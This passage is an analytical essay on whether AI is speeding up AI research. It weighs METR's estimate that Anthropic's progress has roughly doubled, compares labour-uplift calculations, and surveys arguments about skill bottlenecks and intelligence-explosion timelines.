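At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic made roughly two years' progress in one year. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

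METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. The current pace is 1.9 times the earlier rate, so if the 80% guess is right, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This is the most direct evidence available on whether weak non-research skills will soon hold Anthropic back, but outsiders can't tell how good it is. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including analysis of several specific bottlenecks. The public version doesn't show whether METR examined integration or research taste and found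 no problem, or mainly considered chips and data.

Another weakness is that the index measures well-specified tasks. If a laboratory's models began improving twice as fast at programming problems with known answers but no faster at deciding which experiments to run, the index would still show the pace of progress doubling.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In a document released in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of that document with a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic's safety policy attaches a threshold to a factor of two, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section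 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early warning threshold. But the interval around the 1.97 estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't be distinguished from 2.

### Did AI cause the faster pace?

A faster pace is evidence about bottlenecks only if AI caused it. If Anthropic sped up because it hired well or found a better way to train models, coding agents might still be making little difference.

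A plausible rival explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is that the company may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. The forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credits coding agents with that speed-up, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so each company has sped up once, by about the same factor.

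This would also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. OpenAI's faster progress would already be part of the earlier rate, so the increase would be smaller. But the argument explains how the acceleration began better than why it has continued. METR already accepts that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025, and its 80% figure is about the current speed-up. METR also saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning, which nostalgebraist didn't, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

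It is also open to dispute whether progress made a single jump, sped up lastingly, or did both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview combined with a pace of about 1.6 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. dprkay thinks progress is now at about twice the old rate but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

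Some of Anthropic's staff put less weight on AI. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, described only as a "non-AI factor". These are only a few opinions, but they come from people who know what changed. A guess of 80% therefore looks defensible, but AI's true share could be much lower.

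### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

METR estimates that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues that if this is right, AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. The argument has three steps.

The first separates software from training compute. Models improve because researchers find better algorithms and because companies train on more chips. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so software has to supply all of the extra speed. If software normally accounts for two-thirds of progress and training compute for one-third, then the factor m by which software progress must speed up is given by

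1/3 + (2/3)m = 2, so m = 2.5

If each normally accounts for half, m is 3. Cotra gets the same range, 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration.

Cotra then applies the square-root rule, which gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. Under this rule, making software progress 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which raises the required uplift over time. Suppose, for illustration, that labour and experiment compute had each been growing 50% a year, just enough to keep software progress steady. After four months at 2.5 times the old pace, the laboratory is six months ahead of where it would have been. To maintain the faster pace, it needs an extra six months' growth in both inputs, a factor of 1.22. If labour has to supply all of this, it must rise by a further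 factor of 1.22², or about 1.5. The required uplift therefore rises from 6.25 (2.5²) to about 9, and after a full year it would be about 21.

Cotra estimates roughly tenfold, but says that much more or much less is plausible. This caution is justified because the answer depends heavily on how long AI has been driving the pace of progress.

Ryan Greenblatt had done a similar calculation some months earlier, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt also assumes that software supplies two-thirds of progress, but gives labour slightly more weight than compute:

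software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Doubling overall progress then takes about a 5.3-fold uplift in serial labour, meaning that everyone works faster, as in Cotra's time warp.

The estimates of five and ten conflict less than they appear to. Greenblatt's figure falls within Cotra's range of 4 to 9 after the second step, and most of the remaining difference comes from the third step, which Greenblatt deliberately leaves out. The weight given to labour matters more than this difference. Greenblatt also considers weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with these, doubling progress would require an uplift of about 21 and 3.7 respectively.

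Using METR's central estimates instead of the round figure of 2 also lowers the result. If AI alone raised the pace to 1.7 times, both methods give an uplift of about 4 before allowing for used-up ideas. If the right starting point is 1.4, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase, the uplift is about 2.

### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, also of METR, started from the other end. Kwa (2026) took the eightfold rise in code per person that Anthropic reported and asked how much more research its staff must be getting done. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and coding and other work combine in the Cobb-Douglas way described earlier, the uplift is

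8^0.5 = 2.83

This assumes that AI helps only with code. Kwa then varied σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest of a researcher's work.

| σ | Implied speed-up in coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
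| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes because the amount of code reflects how useful researchers find it. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding far faster for output to rise eightfold. If extra code is very useful, they spend more time on it, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The usefulness of extra code and the size of the speed-up therefore nearly offset each other, partly because of a mathematical coincidence at values close to eight.

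The figures are also evidence against strong complementarity. Kwa doubts that coding has become more than 23 times faster or that Anthropic's staff now spend less than 17% of their time on it, which implies a σ of at least 0.5.

All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be and that researchers divide their time sensibly. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task as those who could not. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by the central estimate of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold. Kwa then allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and gets an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1.

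Some of the extra code may also have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other, and a complete redo of a project's statistical method for a single check.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree with the argument. Under Greenblatt's conversion, that uplift would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. That is lower than METR's main estimate, but Kwa's data stop in the second quarter of 2026 and exclude help with work other than coding. If AI also made that work 1.3 times faster, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

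### If the other work is a strict complement

If Kwa is wrong about substitution, and no amount of code can make up for a shortage of other work, researchers can still shift the time they save on coding to that work, so Amdahl's law applies. If coding took half their time and now takes none, they can do twice as much of everything else and complete twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. In that case, at least three-quarters of the code that Anthropic's staff now write would have to be padding or of no use to research.

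If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains after trimming has little value, an eightfold increase in lines is only a 2.2-fold increase in useful code. So the code figures alone can't rule out a hard limit of this kind.

The pace of progress provides a second check. The next table is based on Greenblatt's conversion and the most favourable assumption possible, that AI makes the rest of the work instantaneous.

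| Share of researchers' original work that AI doesn't speed up | Maximum labour uplift | Maximum pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 3.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 5 times | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 3.8 times |

Whether METR's result rules out a large bottleneck depends on which of its estimates is closest to the truth. If AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, as METR's central figures imply, the work AI doesn't help with can't have taken up more than about a quarter of researchers' time. If Cotra's tenfold uplift is right, that work can't have taken up more than a tenth. But if the true figure is 1.4, of which AI explains 80%, a laboratory where AI helps with only half the work would fit the data almost perfectly.

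Even the higher estimates of AI's effect on progress are consistent with AI being unable to help with a skill that takes up little of researchers' time. Researchers whom Owen interviewed in 2024 described planning as vital but quick. If choosing experiments took 5% of researchers' time, Anthropic's progress could have doubled even if AI gave no help with that choice. The evidence that AI helps with some skills besides coding is much stronger than the evidence that it helps with all of them.

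### How much staff reports add

Anthropic staff have informally reported that internal models now give them an uplift of about 12 times, which lends some support to Cotra's figure of ten. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly close, but there are good reasons to give it little weight.

People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools was part of the reason, and that hardly applies to Anthropic's staff in late 2026, but nobody has shown that the staff's estimates are accurate.

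It is also unclear what the staff are estimating. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week on ordinary work, at twice the old speed, and the other half having agents build charts and tools that would have taken 400 hours by hand. Without AI, the same output would have taken 440 hours, so the researcher could honestly report an 11-fold speed-up. But the researcher has done only as much ordinary work as in a week without AI, and all of the gain is in charts and tools that wouldn't have seemed worth making a year earlier. METR says extra tasks like these are one reason estimates of speed can exceed the gain in value, though it adds that measures of speed can also miss some benefits.

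An earlier figure from Anthropic shows how much the definition matters. In a March 2026 survey, the median respondent reported a fourfold gain in output from Mythos Preview. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the true serial uplift was four. He guessed about 1.55, and thought well-informed employees would probably give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. Anthropic apparently didn't take the survey literally either, because it estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of roughly 40, about ten times what it observed. Under Greenblatt's conversion, a serial uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast.

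In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions. A rise from 4 to 12 in staff reports probably means that the tools have become more useful, but it can't show whether the uplift is closer to three or to ten.

But Greenblatt's low guess also has problems. An uplift of 1.55 implies that progress was only about 1.2 times as fast, and Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's main estimate is well above that range. Unless METR has credited AI with work that others did, sceptical outsiders underestimated how much agents were already helping.

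### Naam's case against a strong effect

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, reaches a more sceptical conclusion from public data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster progress would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest, and that AI use inside companies brings sharply diminishing returns despite the impressive usage figures. He sees no runaway acceleration in benchmark curves. Ideas also keep getting harder to find, so companies may need better AI just to maintain their current pace.

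Naam published this in September, before METR's assessment, and his reading of the curves now looks weaker. METR could include unreleased models, which he couldn't. But its estimate for Anthropic is a doubling of speed, which is not runaway progress, and the figure of 1.4 for all developers is even closer to what he describes.

His argument about diminishing returns has held up better, and Cotra's calculation supports it. If it takes about ten times the labour to make progress twice as fast, most of the extra labour is going into overcoming the shortage of experiment compute and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Similarly, researchers in OpenAI's logs used far more tokens but ran only slightly more experiments. Naam and Cotra disagree much more about how quickly the uplift will keep growing than about how little each extra unit of labour achieves.

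Growth in compute also complicates the test, and METR's finding on training runs doesn't resolve this. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year. Under Greenblatt's weights, that multiplies research input by about 1.6 each year without any help from agents. Steady growth was already part of the earlier pace of progress, so it can't explain an acceleration. But if Anthropic's budget for experiments grew unusually quickly in 2026, or if Anthropic used it more effectively, some of the speed-up that METR credits to AI would actually be due to compute.

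### Why the pace can't locate the next bottleneck

METR's result counts against the view that AI research had already reached a hard limit. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if extra research labour were nearly useless without faster growth in compute, Anthropic couldn't have doubled its pace while its training compute grew at the usual rate. But Davidson thinks the result provides little evidence about milder and more plausible views, on which a shortage of compute would stop progress from going more than several times faster than today. The result also doesn't rule out the possibility that many new algorithms work only at larger scales, so that researchers can't find them until training runs grow.

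The same reasoning applies to skills. Two laboratories could each have a fivefold labour uplift for different reasons. In the first, AI makes every part of the work five times faster. In the second, it makes 90% of the work nine times faster but doesn't help with the remaining 10%, which is choosing experiments. Both would improve their models at about 1.9 times the old pace, and METR's index would be the same for both.

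If AI then becomes five times faster at everything it already helps with, the first laboratory's uplift rises to 25 and its pace to about 4.2 times the old one. The second laboratory's uplift rises only to 8.3, and its pace to about 2.5 times the old one. The second laboratory's gain in pace is less than half the first's because of a weakness that did not show in the earlier overall figures.

Data on how researchers spend their time would reveal the difference much earlier. In the first laboratory, choosing experiments takes 10% of their hours, as it always has. In the second, it already takes 50% before the new improvement, and 83% afterwards. Kwa also suggests using data on researchers' time, though to estimate how well coding can substitute for other work. OpenAI has begun to study how its researchers spend their time. If METR saw comparable figures at Anthropic, they are not in the part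 that the public can read.

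## Whether uneven skills stop the feedback loop or only slow it

Suppose Anthropic's agents turn out to be good at everything except choosing experiments. There are three views of what would happen next:

- The missing skill stops the feedback loop for good.
- It delays the loop until AI learns the skill.
- The loop bypasses it, because AI's other strengths make up for it.

Even on the first view, AI would keep improving, because people would still choose experiments. Only the acceleration would end.

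The claim that uneven skills would stop the feedback loop permanently depends on the most premises: research needs a skill, nothing else can replace it, people can't supply enough of it, and AI never learns it. The last premise is hard to defend, since people learn these skills from experience and there is no known reason why a machine couldn't. It is easier to defend the claim that AI can't learn them inside a laboratory, however fast it thinks. Reed (2026) makes a similar argument about skills outside AI research in *The Goodhart Singularity*, on the grounds that nobody gets good at most things without practice.

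A delay also requires a skill that research needs and can't replace, but it assumes that AI will eventually learn that skill. The best evidence for this assumption is how many skills AI has already gained. In 2021 it couldn't reliably do arithmetic, and it could write only short pieces of code that a person had to check. Anyone who assumed then that AI would gain no new skills would have ruled out most of what agents now do at OpenAI. But we can't tell from this record when AI will learn the next skill, and the most dramatic gains have been in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

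AI can bypass a skill it hasn't learned if another strength can replace it. For example, an agent can run 700 cheap experiments instead of choosing 20 good ones. A bypass is also possible if the progress that laboratories want doesn't depend much on that skill.

### Why these skills are hard to train

Reinforcement learning works best when scores are quick, plentiful and reliable. If a coding attempt takes ten minutes to run and score, one machine produces 144 results a day, whereas a three-month research project produces only one result in that time.

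That one result is also ambiguous. Suppose good management raises a project's chance of success from 50% to 55%. A laboratory would need to run about 1,600 projects under each style of management to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. It could run that many coding attempts in an afternoon, but no company runs that many large research projects. Daniel Paleka makes the same point about research taste in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, where he argues that the results that show whether an idea was good are sparse and arrive long after the idea.

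Language models also learn from text, but most text about management is poor training data for this skill because it describes the work instead of recording somebody doing it. A program is a record of somebody doing the work, which is one reason models learned to code so quickly. Reed, who draws this distinction, compares learning from descriptions, such as a book about running a laboratory, to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, on chess commentary instead of games.

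Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is much more optimistic overall but accepts this part of the problem. Data on coding is abundant, but much less data demonstrates good research taste. If reinforcement learning keeps producing skills that don't transfer well, companies may have to build training data for most parts of the research job separately, which could be slow. At Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, an engineer typically spends a week building one to fix a single failure seen in a leading model, according to Reed.

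### Can laboratories train them anyway?

AI companies have records that nobody else has. Paleka points out that researchers do much of their work at a keyboard, so a laboratory could log their actions and train a model to imitate them. Paleka proposes this for jobs such as monitoring experiments and finding anomalies in data, but thinks nobody really knows how to train taste.

Models could probably learn some taste from logs too, since GPT-4.1 became much better at predicting which of two ideas would work after training on past results. But a company's logs contain results only for the experiments it ran. If managers approved 100 proposals out of 1,000, nobody knows how the other 900 would have turned out, and a model trained on the logs would learn the managers' blind spots along with their good judgement. The company could find out by running a random sample of the rejected proposals, which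 would be affordable for small tests but hardly for runs on 100,000 GPUs.

Imitation also tends to produce a model about as good as the people it imitates. That may be enough, because if an AI chose experiments only as well as a good researcher but took a minute instead of an afternoon, human speed would no longer limit the process.

A second reply is that an AI company can direct its faster research at whichever skill is weakest. Forethought argues that such a company is unusually well placed to do this, because the work it wants to automate happens in its own offices. It can study where agents go wrong, then have AI spend a long time writing good demonstrations, scoring guides and practice tasks. It also has a strong incentive, since its researchers will spend more and more of their time on whatever AI can't do.

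Designing good practice in research judgement itself takes research judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its researchers found none of the designs useful. An AI with poor judgement might write a scoring guide that rewards proposals for sounding wise. People would have to write the first good scoring guides and check that higher scores meant better decisions, and both take time. So this reply is a good reason to expect a delay rather than a permanent stop, but the delay could be long.

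Faster research can also reopen skill gaps that training had closed. Today's models understand current methods partly because people have written millions of posts and programs that use them. When AI invents a new method, no such material exists, so the next model may be worse at using the new method than the old one. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". Companies can address this by generating training material or finding ways for models to learn from fewer examples, but both slow research down.

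Forethought still expects progress to accelerate because the proportional slowdown should be about the same at every step. Suppose successive doublings of software quality would have taken 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months, and each now takes 50% longer. They would take 18, 15.7 and 13.6 months, so progress would be slower but would still accelerate. If the proportional slowdown grows with each step, progress may stop accelerating. With multipliers of 1.5, 1.8 and 2.1, for example, the doublings would take 18, 18.8 and 19.1 months. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, but that is a judgement, and nobody has yet seen AI replace the methods it learned from people.

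The third reply is that people can supply the missing skill until AI learns it. Forethought expects human experts to remain useful until fairly deep into an intelligence explosion. But they work at human speed, so it matters how quickly their share of the work shrinks.

### When people keep a tenth of the work

Suppose people still do 10% of the work in AI research, measured by how long it took before AI, and do it no faster than they used to. AI does the rest and takes over more each year, halving the human share. By Amdahl's law, the maximum speedup of research work is one divided by the human share.

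The table also shows the speedup if AI does its share of the work 50 times faster than people did. The last column converts the maximum speedup of the work into a maximum pace for overall AI progress, using the weights Ryan Greenblatt used for labour, chips and software.

| Year | Human share | Maximum speedup of the work | Speedup if AI is 50 times faster | Maximum pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
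| 0 | 10% | 10 times | 8.5 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 5% | 20 times | 14.5 times | 3.8 times |
| 2 | 2.5% | 40 times | 22.5 times | 5.4 times |
| 3 | 1.25% | 80 times | 31 times | 7.8 times |

This only delays the feedback loop, because the human share eventually becomes small enough to allow any given speedup. A 100-fold speedup becomes possible after about 3.3 years, when the share reaches 1%, and a 1,000-fold speedup after 6.6 years. If AI had learned all the skills at once, neither speedup would have required a wait.

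However, if the human share of the work halves only once a year, progress won't keep accelerating, because ideas also get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, and human work remains the limit, software improvement would settle at a very fast but steady rate of about 2.8-fold a year. For growth to keep accelerating, each halving of the human share has to come sooner than the last. This could happen if better AI itself closes the gap, but each doubling of software quality would have to cut the human share by more than about 37%.

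Suppose people's share of the work falls to 5% and stays there, because the remaining work needs a skill that AI can't learn. If AI goes from 50 to 500 times faster than people at its own part, the overall speedup rises from 14.5 to 19.3, and no further gain in AI's speed can raise it past 20. The laboratory still gets far more done than before AI, but once it nears the limit, each doubling of software quality takes about a third longer than the last. Hiring more people with the missing skill would help, if the company could find them.

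All of this assumes nothing can replace the human work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, the value Tadepalli used, the ceiling at a 5% share would be about 2,200 times instead of 20 times. AI would still lack the skill, but a shortage of chips would probably limit research long before a shortage of people did.

### Lambert's "lossy" self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects the human part of the work to remain important. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, Lambert divides the explosion argument into three assumptions: AI can keep improving itself, each generation brings larger gains than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. Lambert accepts that AI now plays a central part in building AI but expects friction to undermine all three, making progress more linear than exponential.

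One source of friction is that AI can automate only research that is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together and track many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the later stage that makes a model useful to people, lies in getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. An earlier attempt at automation, AutoML, aimed to find better model designs automatically. It was immensely hyped during Lambert's doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed Lambert's job.

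Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can use 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many people could think of 300 to 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a related problem for forecasts that estimate the strength of the loop from historical growth rates. If research effort suddenly grows much faster than it used to, how the work is divided may matter much more than before.

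Lambert's third friction is that people will keep competing over who gets money and chips. Lambert doesn't expect this to slow progress much.

These are good reasons to expect each round of improvement to achieve less than a simple model predicts, but they don't show that progress will be linear. If friction removes 30% of every gain, for example, the loop can still accelerate as long as the remaining 70% outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Progress stays linear only if friction grows about as fast as AI improves. To argue that it does, Lambert cites the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. The passage Lambert quotes about Allen also cites a separate study of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patent counts are very weak evidence of how quickly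 ideas get harder to find in AI.

By October, Lambert had become more optimistic about what AI can automate. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering large GPU systems within a few years. Lambert also thinks it reasonable to expect AI to automate pretraining research in two to three years, at least the choice of designs and data for the current kind of model.

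Lambert still doubts that any of this will make models dramatically different in nature. In March, Lambert named continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release, as an advance that might need a new idea. If both predictions are right, the human share of the work will fall quickly for today's kind of model but stop falling for the work of inventing the next kind. How much that matters depends on how capable today's kind can become.

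### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed's essay is named after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre would have only its own tests to aim at, so Reed expects its scores to rise while its ability in the outside world lags far behind.

Reed thinks AI will have to learn most skills by working in the real economy, which is slow and expensive. Reed argues that better AI can't avoid this by learning from less data, because for most jobs the relevant data doesn't exist. Simulations don't solve the problem either, because AI that has never done a job can't tell whether it has simulated the job correctly. Some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows exactly what customers will buy until somebody offers it to them.

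This argument is stronger for managing a large company or designing military drones than for AI research. AI companies already use their agents on real research, so the agents get the practice Reed says they need. Reed makes a similar exception for coding, where Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. The feedback loop could therefore run for a long time even if Reed is right about everything else.

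But AI research isn't completely separate from the rest of the economy. A laboratory has to know whether a new model is better for the people who use it, and Lambert notes a long-standing gap between models that score better and models that users find more productive. If every new generation needed three weeks of real use before the company could trust the results, there could be at most about 17 generations a year. That limit wouldn't matter today, but it would in a very fast explosion.

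Forethought's main answer to arguments like Reed's is that a learning algorithm can transfer well even when a trained model doesn't. A model trained on chess is bad at Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn either game. So automated researchers might find an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do, then use it to train AI for other jobs. If 1,000 people in one job recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from.

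Reed doubts that AI could recognise such an algorithm without trying it on a wide range of real problems. Forethought suggests developing it on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones, such as computer games, accounting software and government IT systems, along with a few real-world tasks. This seems a good plan for ordinary office work, but it suits directing frontier research less well, because few people do that job and each might complete only one project in four months. An algorithm that learned as efficiently as people wouldn't need more projects than they do, but it would still have to wait for the results.

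### Faster research without automated researchers

Paleka thinks that asking when AI can carry out whole projects is the wrong way to forecast the pace of research. Laboratories can already speed up their researchers, without further advances in machine learning, by having AI write code from instructions, look for bugs and watch experiments. These tasks take up a lot of researchers' time, and there are clear ways to produce training data for them.

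Suppose a researcher needs five days to go from one idea to the next: three to write and debug the code, one to run the experiment, and one to study the result and decide what to try. If AI reduces the coding time to almost nothing, each round takes about two days, and the researcher gets through roughly 2.5 times as many rounds even though the AI makes no research decisions.

This fits METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled while people still set the direction. But Paleka's title goes too far, because in the example the round takes at least two days however much coding improves. AI's weakness at research decisions is therefore little evidence against research going twice as fast, but fairly strong evidence against it going 20 times as fast.

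Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that AI can go much further without the skills it lacks. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but on November 13 he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

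AI's progress in mathematics did a lot to change Patel's mind. The philosopher Toby Ord had written that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel responds that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, without either ability. Patel adds that such abilities matter less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand concepts, while an AI company mostly wants a method that works, even if nobody can explain why.

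Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, introduced in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers already saw the value of attention, its central mechanism. On this view, progress often comes from persistence and connecting known ideas, and AI is very good at both.

This example looks easier in hindsight than it was. In 2015 there would have been many other promising combinations of known ideas, most of which would have failed. Somebody had to decide which ones to test at scale, where each bad guess is far more expensive than in mathematics.

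Another objection, from Cindy Wu, is that most of the work in building general AI is turning vague goals into scores that a model can't game. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good scores already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

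Patel also commissioned a study of why pretraining improved between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly because of better filtering and better synthetic text, and machine-learning researchers can improve both without expertise in other fields.

This answer works well for pretraining, where the score is close to what the company wants, but less well when a company has to weigh several scores against each other or decide whether a small gain on one justifies a large training run. Patel's case for a bypass is therefore strongest for improvements to today's methods, where Lambert now also expects rapid automation. They disagree about whether enough of those improvements would produce AI that can do everything else. Patel expects them to compress all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year.

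### Why Erdil expects a longer wait

Ege Erdil, who worked at Epoch AI and is now at Google DeepMind, expects AI to automate the rest of the economy more slowly. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), his median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, and he gave about a 30% chance that it would happen within ten.

Part of the case is based on revenue. Erdil estimated that AI able to do all remote work would earn about $20 trillion a year. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would earn that much in seven or eight years if its revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate. But Erdil expected its growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000.

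Erdil also doubted that AI would automate AI research long before other work. A researcher's job is messy and full of details that coding tests leave out, so automating it shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general. Even if AI could do the job, experiments would still need chips and data. AI's advantage in speed and cost should also shrink as it takes on tasks that human brains do well. In Erdil's comparison, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at agentic tasks.

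Erdil called the arguments against a runaway software loop "not very strong", but still saw only about a 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for several months without much growth in chips.

Erdil's timelines have since shortened, but not by much. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion from November 27, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, put that chance above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as learning inefficiently from data would then disappear fairly quickly. This view relies on the argument that faster research can fix AI's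 weakest skills.

Events since 2025 count against Erdil's expectation that algorithmic progress wouldn't accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right that AI is responsible for most of the doubling at Anthropic, a substantial acceleration has already happened, and AI is still far from automating most jobs. The doubling is much weaker evidence against Erdil's doubts about a tenfold acceleration. With Greenblatt's weights, if people still did 10% of the work at their old speed, AI could double the pace of progress by doing the rest about ten times faster, but it couldn't triple the pace however fast it did its part.
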